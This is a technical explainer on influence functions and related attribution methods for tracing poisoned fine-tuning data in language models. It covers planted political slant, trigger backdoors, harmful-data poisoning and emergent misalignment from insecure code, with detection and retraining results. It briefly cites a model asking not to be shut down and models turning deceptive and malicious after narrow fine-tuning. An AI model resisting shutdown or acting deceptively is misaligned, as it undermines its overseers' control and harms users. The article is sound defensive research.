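An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. The idea comes from 1970s statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made it practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The derivation replaces the choice between keeping and removing an example with a dial. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

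$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\big[J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\varepsilon = -1/N$ the extra weight cancels the weight the example already had, which removes it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

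$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss, which is how quickly that loss's gradient changes as the parameters change.

The developer cares about the model's answers, not its parameters, and this is where the query comes in. It is a number $f(\theta)$ that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the log-probability of a critical answer about Tarnwick. If $q$ is its gradient, the chain rule gives

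$$\text{influence of } z = \frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -q^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

Multiplying the influence by $-1/N$ gives the predicted change in $f$ from removing the example, $\frac{1}{N}q^{\top}H^{-1}g$. A positive influence means the example raised $f$. Some papers report the effect of removal instead, which reverses the sign and puts the responsible examples at the bottom of the list.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $g$ is the example's push on the parameters, $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a change in the parameters, and $q$ measures how much that change affects the answer. Where thousands of other examples constrain the parameters, the curvature is high, so one more example hardly changes them.

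### A model that is one number

Suppose the whole model is a single number $\theta$, the mean of ten stance scores. Nine of the scores are 0 and one is 1, so $\theta$ is 0.1. Training finds this mean if the loss on each score $s$ is $\frac12(\theta - s)^2$.

The query is the model's value, so $q = 1$, and the curvature of this loss is also 1. The odd example's gradient is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. The predicted change from removing it is $-0.9/10 = -0.09$, which would leave the model at 0.01. Retraining on the nine remaining scores gives exactly 0.

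If two of the ten scores are 1, the model's value is 0.2 and each of those two examples has a gradient of −0.8. The formula predicts that removing either one changes the value by −0.08. Adding the two predictions gives −0.16, which would leave the value at 0.04. The true value after removing both is again 0, so the error has grown from 0.01 to 0.04.

The error arises because the formula always divides by ten, even though only nine or eight examples remain after the removal. Dividing by the number that remain gives the exact answers, $-0.9/9 = -0.1$ and $-1.6/8 = -0.2$. Each removal leaves less data to constrain the model, and a calculation made before any removals doesn't account for this.

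More generally, if a share $p$ of the scores are 1, the summed prediction for removing all of them leaves the model at $p^2$ instead of 0. When 1% of the scores are 1, the error is a negligible 0.0001. When 90% are, the formula predicts that removing them all would lower the model only from 0.9 to 0.81.

For a planted view, the relevant $p$ is probably the poisoned share of examples about the target. In Yan and colleagues' data, 520 of the 527 examples about Biden were poisoned. If one parameter held the model's stance on Biden and only those examples affected it, $p$ would be 0.987, and the formula would predict almost no change from removing the poison, because a model that already fits the poisoned examples well has small gradients on them. The ranking of examples can still be right when the predicted size of the change is badly wrong, but noise distorts very small gradients more easily.

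### Damping, and what the formula then measures

Real networks break the assumptions of the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or even curves downwards. Since the formula divides by the curvature, a nearly flat direction can produce an enormous score. Damping prevents this by adding a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction:

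$$-q^{\top}(H + \lambda I)^{-1}g$$

Without damping, a push of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 0.0001 would move the parameters by 100, but damping with $\lambda = 0.01$ reduces this to 0.99. In a direction with curvature 5, the same push moves them by about 0.002 with or without damping, so damping only matters where the data barely constrains the model.

Grosse and colleagues also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters. This version never has negative curvature, so with damping the inverse always exists.

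These repairs change what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues describe the result as an approximation to the "proximal Bregman response function", which starts from the finished model and reweights one example while penalising movement away from the model's current parameters and its current predictions on the training data. This adjustment is local, whereas a model that had never seen the example might have developed differently from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations that happen during training.

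The local question is still useful for poisoning, because a developer mostly wants to know which examples support the view in the current model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise measure influence by how the trained model's preferences respond to an example's weight. They check the highest-scoring examples by retraining without them.

### How EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

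The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 billion billion entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Earlier methods approximated $H^{-1}q$ iteratively, often over thousands of steps, each of which required at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers had developed for smaller networks.

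It first treats each layer separately, ignoring any interaction between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one token is the product of two lists of numbers, the activations $a$ that enter the layer and the gradients $s$ at its output. K-FAC, the simpler version, assumes that the two vary independently. The curvature of the layer then splits into two much smaller matrices:

$$G \approx A\otimes S,\qquad A = \text{mean}(aa^{\top}),\quad S = \text{mean}(ss^{\top})$$

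The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million.

K-FAC's independence assumption makes some of its curvature estimates inaccurate. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each measured curvature.

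Computing $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$ first, once for each query, also saves compute, because the developer then needs only a dot product with each training gradient. The developer still has to compute those gradients. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes as much compute as pretraining did, but for an instruction-tuning set it takes roughly as much as one pass through the data. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function*, applied EK-FAC to a set of 50,000 examples poisoned with the "James Bond" attack of Wan and colleagues, though on a very small model.

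One way to save work is to compute gradients only for training examples that share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues tried this, keeping 10,000 candidates per query, but warn that it misses cases where the model generalises between texts with little wording in common. If poisoned economics answers had changed a model's views on criminal justice, this filter would discard them before attribution began. Grosse and colleagues also computed each training gradient once and used it for many queries, storing a compressed version of each query so that hundreds fitted in memory.

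### Leaving out the curvature

The simplest way to avoid inverting $H$ is to replace it with the identity matrix, so that every direction has a curvature of 1. If the query is the loss on a critical answer, the score becomes the dot product of two gradients. TracIn, the best-known method of this kind, adds these products over several checkpoints, the copies of the model that a developer saves during training:

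$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{query}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{query}},\theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $t$. Each term estimates how much one training step on $z$ would lower the loss on the query. It is the same first-order calculation that explains why training on one response shifts another. TracIn therefore follows the course of training, which an influence function computed only at the end can't do. In return, it ignores how strongly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place.

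A made-up example with two directions shows the problem this can cause. The first direction controls something common to most of the data, such as a news-summary style, and has a curvature of 100. The second controls the model's stance on Tarnwick and has a curvature of 1. The query is a critical summary with the gradient (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Score with curvature |
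|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news summary | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.06 |
| Slanted Tarnwick summary | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.02 |

Without curvature, the ordinary summary ranks first because it matches the query's style. The slanted summary ranks well ahead once curvature is included, because thousands of other examples already train the model to write summaries and one more makes little difference.

Real gradients seem to have this problem. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true-or-false, multiple choice and structured data. The gradients of datasets with the same format but different subjects had a corrected similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means identical directions, compared with about 0 for datasets with the same questions but different kinds of format. This pattern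 held for eight models from four families and at every stage of training they checked.

They also examined data selected by LESS, a method that picks instruction-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS picked examples with single-letter answers 3.7 times as often as random selection would. Choosing by format can be useful, since training on the right format can improve a model's test scores. But an investigator looking for the source of an opinion could get many examples that had no part in forming it and only share the query's layout.

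LESS also differs from TracIn in using cosine similarity, which divides each gradient by its length so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. For the training examples, LESS uses gradients adjusted for Adam, a training algorithm that gives each parameter its own step size. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) distinguishes among raw, length-scaled, and Adam-adjusted gradients.

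Attribution that ignores a gradient's size can rank very short examples too high. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled their gradients to equal length and looked for the sentences that had taught a model various facts. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, 22% had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think the scaling caused this, because a single mention makes up much of the gradient of a short text. A bare heading about Tarnwick could outrank a slanted paragraph for the same reason.

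### Compressing the gradients

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for each of 52,000 examples is out of the question. LoGRA, a compression method, multiplies each layer's gradient by a narrow random matrix on either side:

$$\tilde G = P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,(\nabla_W L)\,P_{\text{in}}$$

With 32 random directions on each side, a gradient of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers shrinks to 32 by 32, or 1,024 in total. Random projections preserve dot products on average, so similar gradients tend to stay similar, though the errors grow as the compressed gradients get smaller. LoGRA then estimates the curvature matrix from the compressed gradients, which makes it small enough to invert.

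Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress further by approximating each 32-by-32 table as the product of one column and one row, which needs only 64 numbers. They also keep only the $r$ strongest directions of curvature. At $r = 0$, the score ignores curvature and is a dot product again. This compression let them start from a larger projection, which they found improved the scores more than storing each gradient in finer detail. They ran the method on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

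They measured how much accuracy each simplification loses by retraining a small GPT-2 model on different subsets of its data and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for their best version, 0.31 for LoGRA and 0.06 for plain dot products of gradients compressed to the same size. Leaving out the curvature therefore reduced accuracy far more than compression did.

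The gap was smaller on a model with 7 billion parameters, where retraining would have taken too much compute. Instead, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the examples each method ranked highest and measured how much the query's probability rose. It rose by 0.55 percentage points with LoGRA's examples and 0.41 with those chosen by dot products. This test may favour dot products, because they estimate the effect of such a step.

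In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) nevertheless drop the curvature from LoRIF and use only the network's last four blocks, which let them process all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning set. They argue that they only need to rank examples, not predict the size of an effect. This doesn't fully justify dropping the curvature, because the Tarnwick calculation shows that curvature can reverse a ranking. Their method may still find the right examples in practice, but experiments have to show this, because the derivation doesn't.

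### Comparing internal representations

Some methods don't use parameter gradients. The simplest, often called RepSim, compares the model's activations on a training example with its activations on the query. It can find texts about similar things, but it doesn't estimate the effect of training on them. In the GPT-2 retraining test, its scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the real effects.

A more elaborate version comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They argue that an example's effect is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that noise hides it, and that changes to single parameters have no clear meaning. Their method, RepT, gives each example a signature made of two parts from one layer:

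$$h(z) = \big[\,\text{activation at the last prompt token},\ \ \text{gradient at the first response token}\,\big]$$

This gradient is taken with respect to the activations, so it describes how the model's internal state would have to change to make the training response more likely. Each training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and the query's.

The first half of the signature can't reflect a slant in the response, because it depends only on the prompt. The fair and slanted summaries of Tarnwick's timetable answer the same prompt, so the first halves of their signatures are identical. The summaries also begin with the same words, so the second halves can differ only through the effect of later words, such as "blames", on the gradient at the first word. The signature seems better suited to behaviours that are obvious from the prompt or the start of the response,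 such as a trigger phrase or a harmful request.

### From a gradient score to a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect influence functions with a much simpler test that uses activations. They begin by changing the query. Instead of the probability of an answer, they use the strength of a concept inside the model, $f = v\cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept. For Tarnwick, $v$ could be the average activation over critical answers about the company minus the average over favourable ones. Its influence function is

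$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{query}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The first simplification is the familiar one of setting $H = I$. Both gradients then pass through the activations. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how each parameter affects each activation, the chain rule turns the first gradient into $J_{\text{query}}^{\top}v$ and the second into $J_{\text{train}}^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$. Multiplying them gives

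$$I_v(z) \approx -v^{\top}M\,\nabla_a L(z),\qquad M = J_{\text{query}}J_{\text{train}}^{\top}$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a change learned from the training prompt carries over to the query's prompt. The next step sets $M = I$ as well, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$. This assumes that the change carries over perfectly, whatever the two prompts are about. The formula no longer includes the query's prompt, so a harsh hotel review may count as much as a harsh summary about Tarnwick unless $v$ is specific to the company.

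The remaining gradient, with its minus sign, points from the model's present activations towards ones that would make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues therefore replace it with the difference between two sets of activations, one for the training response $y$ and one for the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

This measure, called the projection difference, comes from earlier research on "persona vectors". The replacement is a plausible approximation that doesn't strictly follow from the formula. Finally, leaving out the model's own response gives the "vector filter", $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which requires no gradients or text generation.

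Dropping the model's own response can change the ranking. Suppose $v$ measures criticism. A slanted Tarnwick summary scores 5, and the model's own summary for the same prompt would score 1. A report on a fatal shipwreck scores 6, and the model's own version would also score 6. The projection difference is 4 for the summary and 0 for the report, since training on the report teaches the model no new negativity. The vector filter compares only the 5 and the 6, so it ranks the report first.

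Both simplified scores need only the original model, so a developer could compute them before fine-tuning. They tend to agree with each other more than with ordinary influence functions, and Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure different notions of influence. Gradient-based scores performed better when the training data had little obvious connection to the behaviour, as when training on mathematical mistakes made a model generally malicious. Tracing a view planted through unrelated text poses the same difficulty.

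### One critical answer as the query

The most obvious query is a single answer that someone has complained about. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a completion given its prompt, $f(\theta) = \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})$. For Tarnwick, the answer might be the sentence describing the end of winter sailings as "another blow to islanders".

Most words in that sentence have nothing to do with the slant, so any training example that makes the model better at writing about Tarnwick, ferries, November or timetables gets a higher score. A fair summary of the company's decision would probably score almost as high as a slanted one, and the contractor who wrote the fair one could come under suspicion.

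Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they looked for the Wikipedia sentences that had taught a model facts such as the capital of France. Only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as France and Paris, and another 66% mentioned just one. Some of those sentences may have contributed, perhaps by making "Paris" a more likely answer to any question, but a developer could learn very little from such a list about who planted a claim connecting the two.

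Kowal and colleagues describe a model trained partly on extreme opinions. It recommended violent revenge in an answer that also happened to mention identity checks and free-speech law. When they used that answer as the query, influence functions gave high scores to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and even food. Using an "evil" direction as the query instead turned up examples about conspiracy theories and criminality.

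This may be less of a problem with larger models. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training examples merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion, they included a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

They also found that training texts had almost no influence when phrases related to the answer came before phrases related to the prompt. A query about Tarnwick should therefore put the company's name in the prompt and the criticism in the answer, because most poisoned instruction data will use that order.

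### Averaging many answers

A developer can collect 50 critical answers about Tarnwick, on fares, ships and timetables, and average their gradients into one query. The details specific to each answer mostly cancel, as they do when a model learns one attitude from 52 different slanted examples. Reddy and colleagues do something similar, scoring a training example by its average similarity to a set of unsafe responses.

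Averaging can't remove features that all the answers share, such as the company's name and possibly a length and format. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) found that the choice of query examples strongly affected how well influence functions detected biased feedback. When the query set didn't separate quality from length, the scores seemed to follow length. The full mixed set still worked reasonably well, so a developer doesn't need a perfect set.

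Short questions with fixed answers are convenient but make the format problem worse. For each target, including Biden, *f-INE* (2025) added 50 of Yan and colleagues' slanted examples to the LIMA dataset and used ten two-option questions as queries. The slanted examples are free-text responses, so given Kim and colleagues' findings, plain gradient similarity might match the Biden questions to other two-option questions instead of to the examples criticizing him.

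In Phantom Transfer, the poisoned examples are short answers, and so is the reply being traced, such as "Catholicism" in response to a question about a favourite religion. Attribution could therefore match that reply to any short answer in the dataset, whether or not that answer carries the planted preference.

### Contrasting a critical answer with a favourable one

A contrast removes much of what the two answers share. The query becomes the difference between their log-probabilities, or margin:

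$$m(\theta) = \log p(\text{critical answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{favourable answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

An example's influence on the margin is its influence on the critical answer minus its influence on the favourable one. The scores in this table are invented.

| Training example | Critical answer | Favourable answer | Contrast | Same contrast for another ferry company | Difference |
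|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted summary about Tarnwick | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fair summary about Tarnwick | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh hotel review | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

When examples are scored on the critical answer alone, the fair summary ranks a close second. Scoring on the contrast rules out the summary but not the hotel review, which makes the model more negative about everything. Subtracting the same contrast for a different company rules out the review too. This second subtraction isn't a standard method, but it follows the same logic as testing a poisoned model on Kamala Harris to check whether an attack on Biden also changed its opinion of her.

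The two answers need to match in length, tone and format, or the contrast will measure those differences instead. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier study that searched for harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety training. Its query was harmful answers minus refusals. The highest-scoring examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. Refusals rarely contain lists, so format may explain part of that result. Even so, training on 100 of those examples made the model much easier to misuse than training on 100 random ones, so the method had found data that does weaken safety training.

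Sindlinger and colleagues compared queries that contrast two answers with queries that use a single answer, for four grammatical rules and for facts. The contrast was essential for two of the rules, including the one that a boy hurts "himself" and not "herself". For the other two rules and for facts, both kinds of query gave fairly similar rankings of the training examples.

A count of critical answers won't work as a query because it changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues had the same problem with grammar tests, which record only whether a model scores the correct sentence higher. They used the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs, where $m$ is the margin in favor of the correct sentence and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and about 0.05 when it is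 3.

That suits their purpose of studying weak preferences. But if it were used unchanged in a poisoning investigation, it would give the least weight to the questions where the planted view is strongest. Averaging the plain margin would avoid this.

### A direction as the query

A direction in activation space doesn't depend on the wording of any one answer, which makes it attractive for tracing an opinion that is expressed in many ways. But the direction can also capture other differences between the examples used to define it. If the critical answers about Tarnwick are more formal than the favourable ones, $v$ will partly measure formality. If $v$ mainly measures criticism in general, complaints about hotels and politicians will score highly too.

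A direction in the parameters, such as the one that Egan and colleagues' method finds, can serve as a query without any test answers. If $f(\theta) = \hat u\cdot\theta$, its gradient is $\hat u$, which replaces $q$ in the formula.

Grosse and colleagues' method can divide an example's score among its tokens for any query. If most of the score for a Tarnwick summary comes from predicting the company's name, the example may score highly only because it mentions the target. If most of it comes from predicting "blames", the slant is a more likely reason. The division is rough because each token's share also depends on the words around it, and the researchers found the signs of individual shares hard to interpret.

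An example that looks irrelevant can still be responsible. For each of 15 grammatical rules, Dai and colleagues set aside every sentence that their filters recognised as a direct example of the rule, then took the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest. Retraining without those 60,000 lowered accuracy on the rule by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing similar random sentences did. So if a query about Tarnwick returns complaints about hotels, the developer can't tell just by reading them that they are errors.

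## How well does attribution find the examples responsible?

Researchers usually test attribution by mixing a known set of poisoned examples into clean data, training a model on the mix, and checking how many of the poisoned examples the method ranks near the top. A common measure is precision, the share of the top-ranked examples that are poisoned. If 250 of 5,000 examples are poisoned, picking at random gives a precision of 5% on average.

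The best attribution methods score almost perfectly when the poisoned examples share an obvious feature with the query, such as a trigger phrase. They do much worse when clean examples share that feature too, which is likely when the poison plants an opinion.

### Reversing the sentiment of a text

Li tested EK-FAC influence on the "James Bond" attack of Wan and colleagues, which teaches a classifier to label any text that mentions Bond as positive. The model was T5-small, smaller than any model in the original attack. Of its 50,000 training examples, 1,000 had Bond's name in place of another person's and a positive label regardless of what the text said. The query was 100 test texts, chosen because the trigger phrase made up an unusually large share of their words.

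A high influence on these texts isn't enough to identify poison, since honest positive reviews also teach the model to answer "positive". Li therefore scored every example twice, the second time after adding words such as "Sorry, NOT" to the test texts to reverse their sentiment. A review that helps the model classify the original text should hurt it on the reversed one, so its influence should change sign. Li flagged the examples whose influence was strong and opposite to that of most examples both times. The reasoning is a little loose, because an example that taught the model to react only to Bond's name should have a similar influence on both versions.

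The test flagged 653 examples, about 1% of the data, and only 23 of them were poisoned. That is a precision of 3.5%, which Li reports as the true positive rate. The true positive rate in the usual sense was 2.3%, since the test missed 977 of the 1,000 poisoned examples. A random selection of 653 would have included about 13 poisoned examples. Flagging examples by their influence alone, without the reversal, gave a precision of 2.8% at best.

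Even so, retraining without the 653 examples brought the share of positive answers back to roughly the clean model's level on the tasks where the attack had worked. Li attributes this to the removal of the 23 poisoned examples, describing them as "critical poisons" that caused most of the attack's effect. That is possible, but the remaining 977 poisoned examples still made up 2% of the data. When Wan and colleagues removed half of their poison, the attack still succeeded 35.2% of the time.

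The attack on T5-small was also weak to begin with. It raised the share of positive answers by about 11 percentage points on the tasks where it worked best, but only from 62.1% to 64.4% over all the tests. An effect this small could disappear through chance differences between training runs, or because the model lost 630 clean examples. Li does not report a run with 653 random examples removed, which would have helped to rule this out.

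T5-small is a poor stand-in for a chatbot. On 15 of the 32 test tasks, it labeled either every text positive or none of them, with or without the poison. The reversal test also needs an output with a clear opposite, and adding "Sorry, NOT" to a request for a summary of Tarnwick's timetable doesn't produce an opposite summary. Li suggests that more complex transformations might extend the method to ordinary text, but didn't try any. The experiment also doesn't measure the model's opinion of James Bond, because the model can only label texts about him.

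### More triggers, weaker influence functions

In an earlier study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues (a group led by a different Li) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. Each dataset contained one, three or five triggers. For an answer set off by one trigger, they counted a method as correct if its top-ranked training example had the same trigger. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

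| Method | Llama 2: 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers | Mistral: 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 72 | 33 | 43 | 82 | 39 | 20 |
| DataInf | 73 | 52 | 26 | 79 | 31 | 16 |
| Activation similarity (RepSim) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

DataInf is a fast approximation to an influence function, designed for LoRA. With five triggers, neither gradient method did better on Mistral than picking a poisoned example at random, which would be right 20% of the time if the triggers were equally common.

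The scoring counts an example as responsible for the answer only if it has the same trigger. But every poisoned example trained the model to obey harmful requests, so one with a different trigger may have contributed too. If an influence function correctly ranked such an example first, the scoring would still count that as a mistake.

In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones. As the harmful share fell from 50% to 8%, the accuracy of dot products on Llama 2 fell from 95% to 0.1%. In one case, the gradient methods traced step-by-step instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression and tips on recycling paper. RepSim traced the same output to instructions for identity theft.

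RepSim's top pick was right at least 96% of the time in these mixtures. But at the 8% share, its top 20 picks included only about half of the 20 harmful examples on Llama 2 and 16% of them on Mistral.

Li and colleagues suggest several reasons why influence functions did badly. Damping can outweigh the curvature, which leaves little more than a dot product between gradients. Gradients may also be unreliable when it is unclear whether training has converged. Their most basic objection is that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless datasets changed Llama 2's parameters equally, but only the harmful ones made it obey harmful requests.

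That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an influence function estimates how a change affects a particular answer and doesn't depend on the total distance moved. The study also didn't test EK-FAC. The study is a good reason to distrust the low-compute approximations of 2024, but it doesn't show whether influence functions can work on language models.

### A near-perfect score on triggered poison

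The same four researchers then developed RepT, which combines the activation at the end of the prompt with a gradient at the start of the response. For their backdoor test, Li and colleagues took 5,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, put a short trigger at the start of 250 prompts and altered the sentiment of the responses. Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B all showed the behaviour on more than 99% of test prompts containing the trigger.

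In a second test, the researchers mixed 250 openly harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones. The table gives the percentage precision on Llama 2 among the top 10 and top 250 examples. Picking examples at random would give a precision of 5%.

| Method | Harmful, top 10 | Harmful, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.1 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| LoGRA | 20.6 | 11.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
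| LESS | 90.4 | 24.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| RepT | 99.6 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.8 |

When LESS is used to find the harmful examples, its highest-ranked results are mostly correct, but clean examples soon appear below them. On the backdoor, most of the gradient methods perform close to chance. RepT's results were just as good on the other two models, and 98.5% of its top 100 were correct when the researchers looked for harmful examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

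The trigger probably explains much of RepT's backdoor score. Every test prompt and all 250 poisoned examples contained it, and half of RepT's signature describes the prompt. A developer who noticed the trigger could have found the same examples with a text search. RepT works without anyone noticing the trigger, but a slanted summary of Tarnwick's timetable doesn't contain one.

The gradient methods did better at tracing factual errors. In this test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a planted mistake, such as giving silver the chemical symbol Na. Depending on the model and the mistake, about 60–98% of the top ten examples returned by ordinary influence functions contained the mistake, compared with 90–100% for RepT. Silver probably hardly came up in the other 900 examples, so a method only had to find the ones about silver. A developer tracing a slant against a little-known company might get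 similar results, as long as the dataset contains few fair examples about it.

The researchers didn't retrain any model without the examples that RepT found.

### When innocent examples resemble the poison

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests whether they can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals, to the clean data, so that some clean examples resemble the unsafe ones.

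Each method's score is the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as an investigator works down its ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01 here.

| Method | Ordinary clean data | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| RepSim, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
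| EK-FAC, on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

RepSim's score falls from nearly perfect to mediocre because it ranks many safe responses alongside the unsafe ones. WildGuard was trained to judge whether a response is harmful, so its score barely changes.

When poisoned examples plant an opinion, the clean examples that resemble them are fair answers about the same target. A developer has good reason to keep these answers, because fair answers about Joe Biden weakened Yan and colleagues' attack. A developer can download a classifier for harmful content, but is unlikely to find one that detects slant against a particular ferry company.

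Other results were more encouraging. Earlier tests of fact tracing had rewarded methods for finding shared words, so Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data with related ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 examples by gradient similarity then included 63% of the relevant ones, compared with 31% for a word-matching search. RepSim did as well as gradient similarity on this test.

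No method performed best on every task. Models fine-tuned on data that LESS chose for three standard tests did no better than models trained on random selections.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Tracing a behaviour to data on a different subject is harder. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Reddy and colleagues recount the original experiments, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the prompt gave a harmless educational reason for it.

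Searching for the affected subject wouldn't find the responsible data here, just as it wouldn't when economics answers changed GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice. The secure examples closely match the insecure ones, so they can serve as a control group.

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They collected each model's clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

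| Model used for the gradients | Its own misaligned answers | The other model's misaligned answers | Its own answers, using the model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.865 | 0.832 | 0.431 |
| Qwen | 0.604 | 0.247 | 0.552 |

The signal is clear on Mistral but much weaker on Qwen, where the unmodified model already scored 0.552.

With Mistral's answers as the query, Qwen's score falls well below 0.5, so secure code usually ranked above insecure code. If a developer had relied on that ranking to remove examples, most of those removed would have been harmless. The query should therefore come from the model under investigation.

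Even an AUC of 0.865 is modest for finding rare examples. If the scores of poisoned and clean examples follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts a false positive rate of 5%, an AUC of 0.865 corresponds to a true positive rate of about 47%, and 0.604 to about 10%. In a dataset of 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned, the developer would find about 242 poisoned examples with the higher AUC or 53 with the lower, along with 2,574 clean ones in either case.

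The experiment may also overstate how well gradients identify the cause. Both models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Some of the difference in scores could therefore reflect which code the model had already seen, whether or not that code made it misaligned. Testing a model trained on a mixture of both would be fairer. The researchers didn't retrain without the high-scoring code, although they did retrain in a separate experiment on general safety.

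### What retraining adds to a detection score

A detection score compares a method's ranking with the researchers' labels. A retraining test checks whether the behaviour fades when the model is retrained without the top-ranked examples. The two can give different results because a model may need only a fraction of the poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

Yan and colleagues' attack on a model's opinion of Biden shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer uses an attribution method to search for their 520 poisoned examples and removes the ones it finds. The last column gives the share of negative answers when the researchers trained Alpaca with as many poisoned examples as would remain.

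| Poisoned examples found | Poisoned examples left | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 52 | 40% |
| 95% | 26 | 26% |

Even if attribution found 90% of the poisoned examples, a model retrained without them would be almost as hostile to Biden as before.

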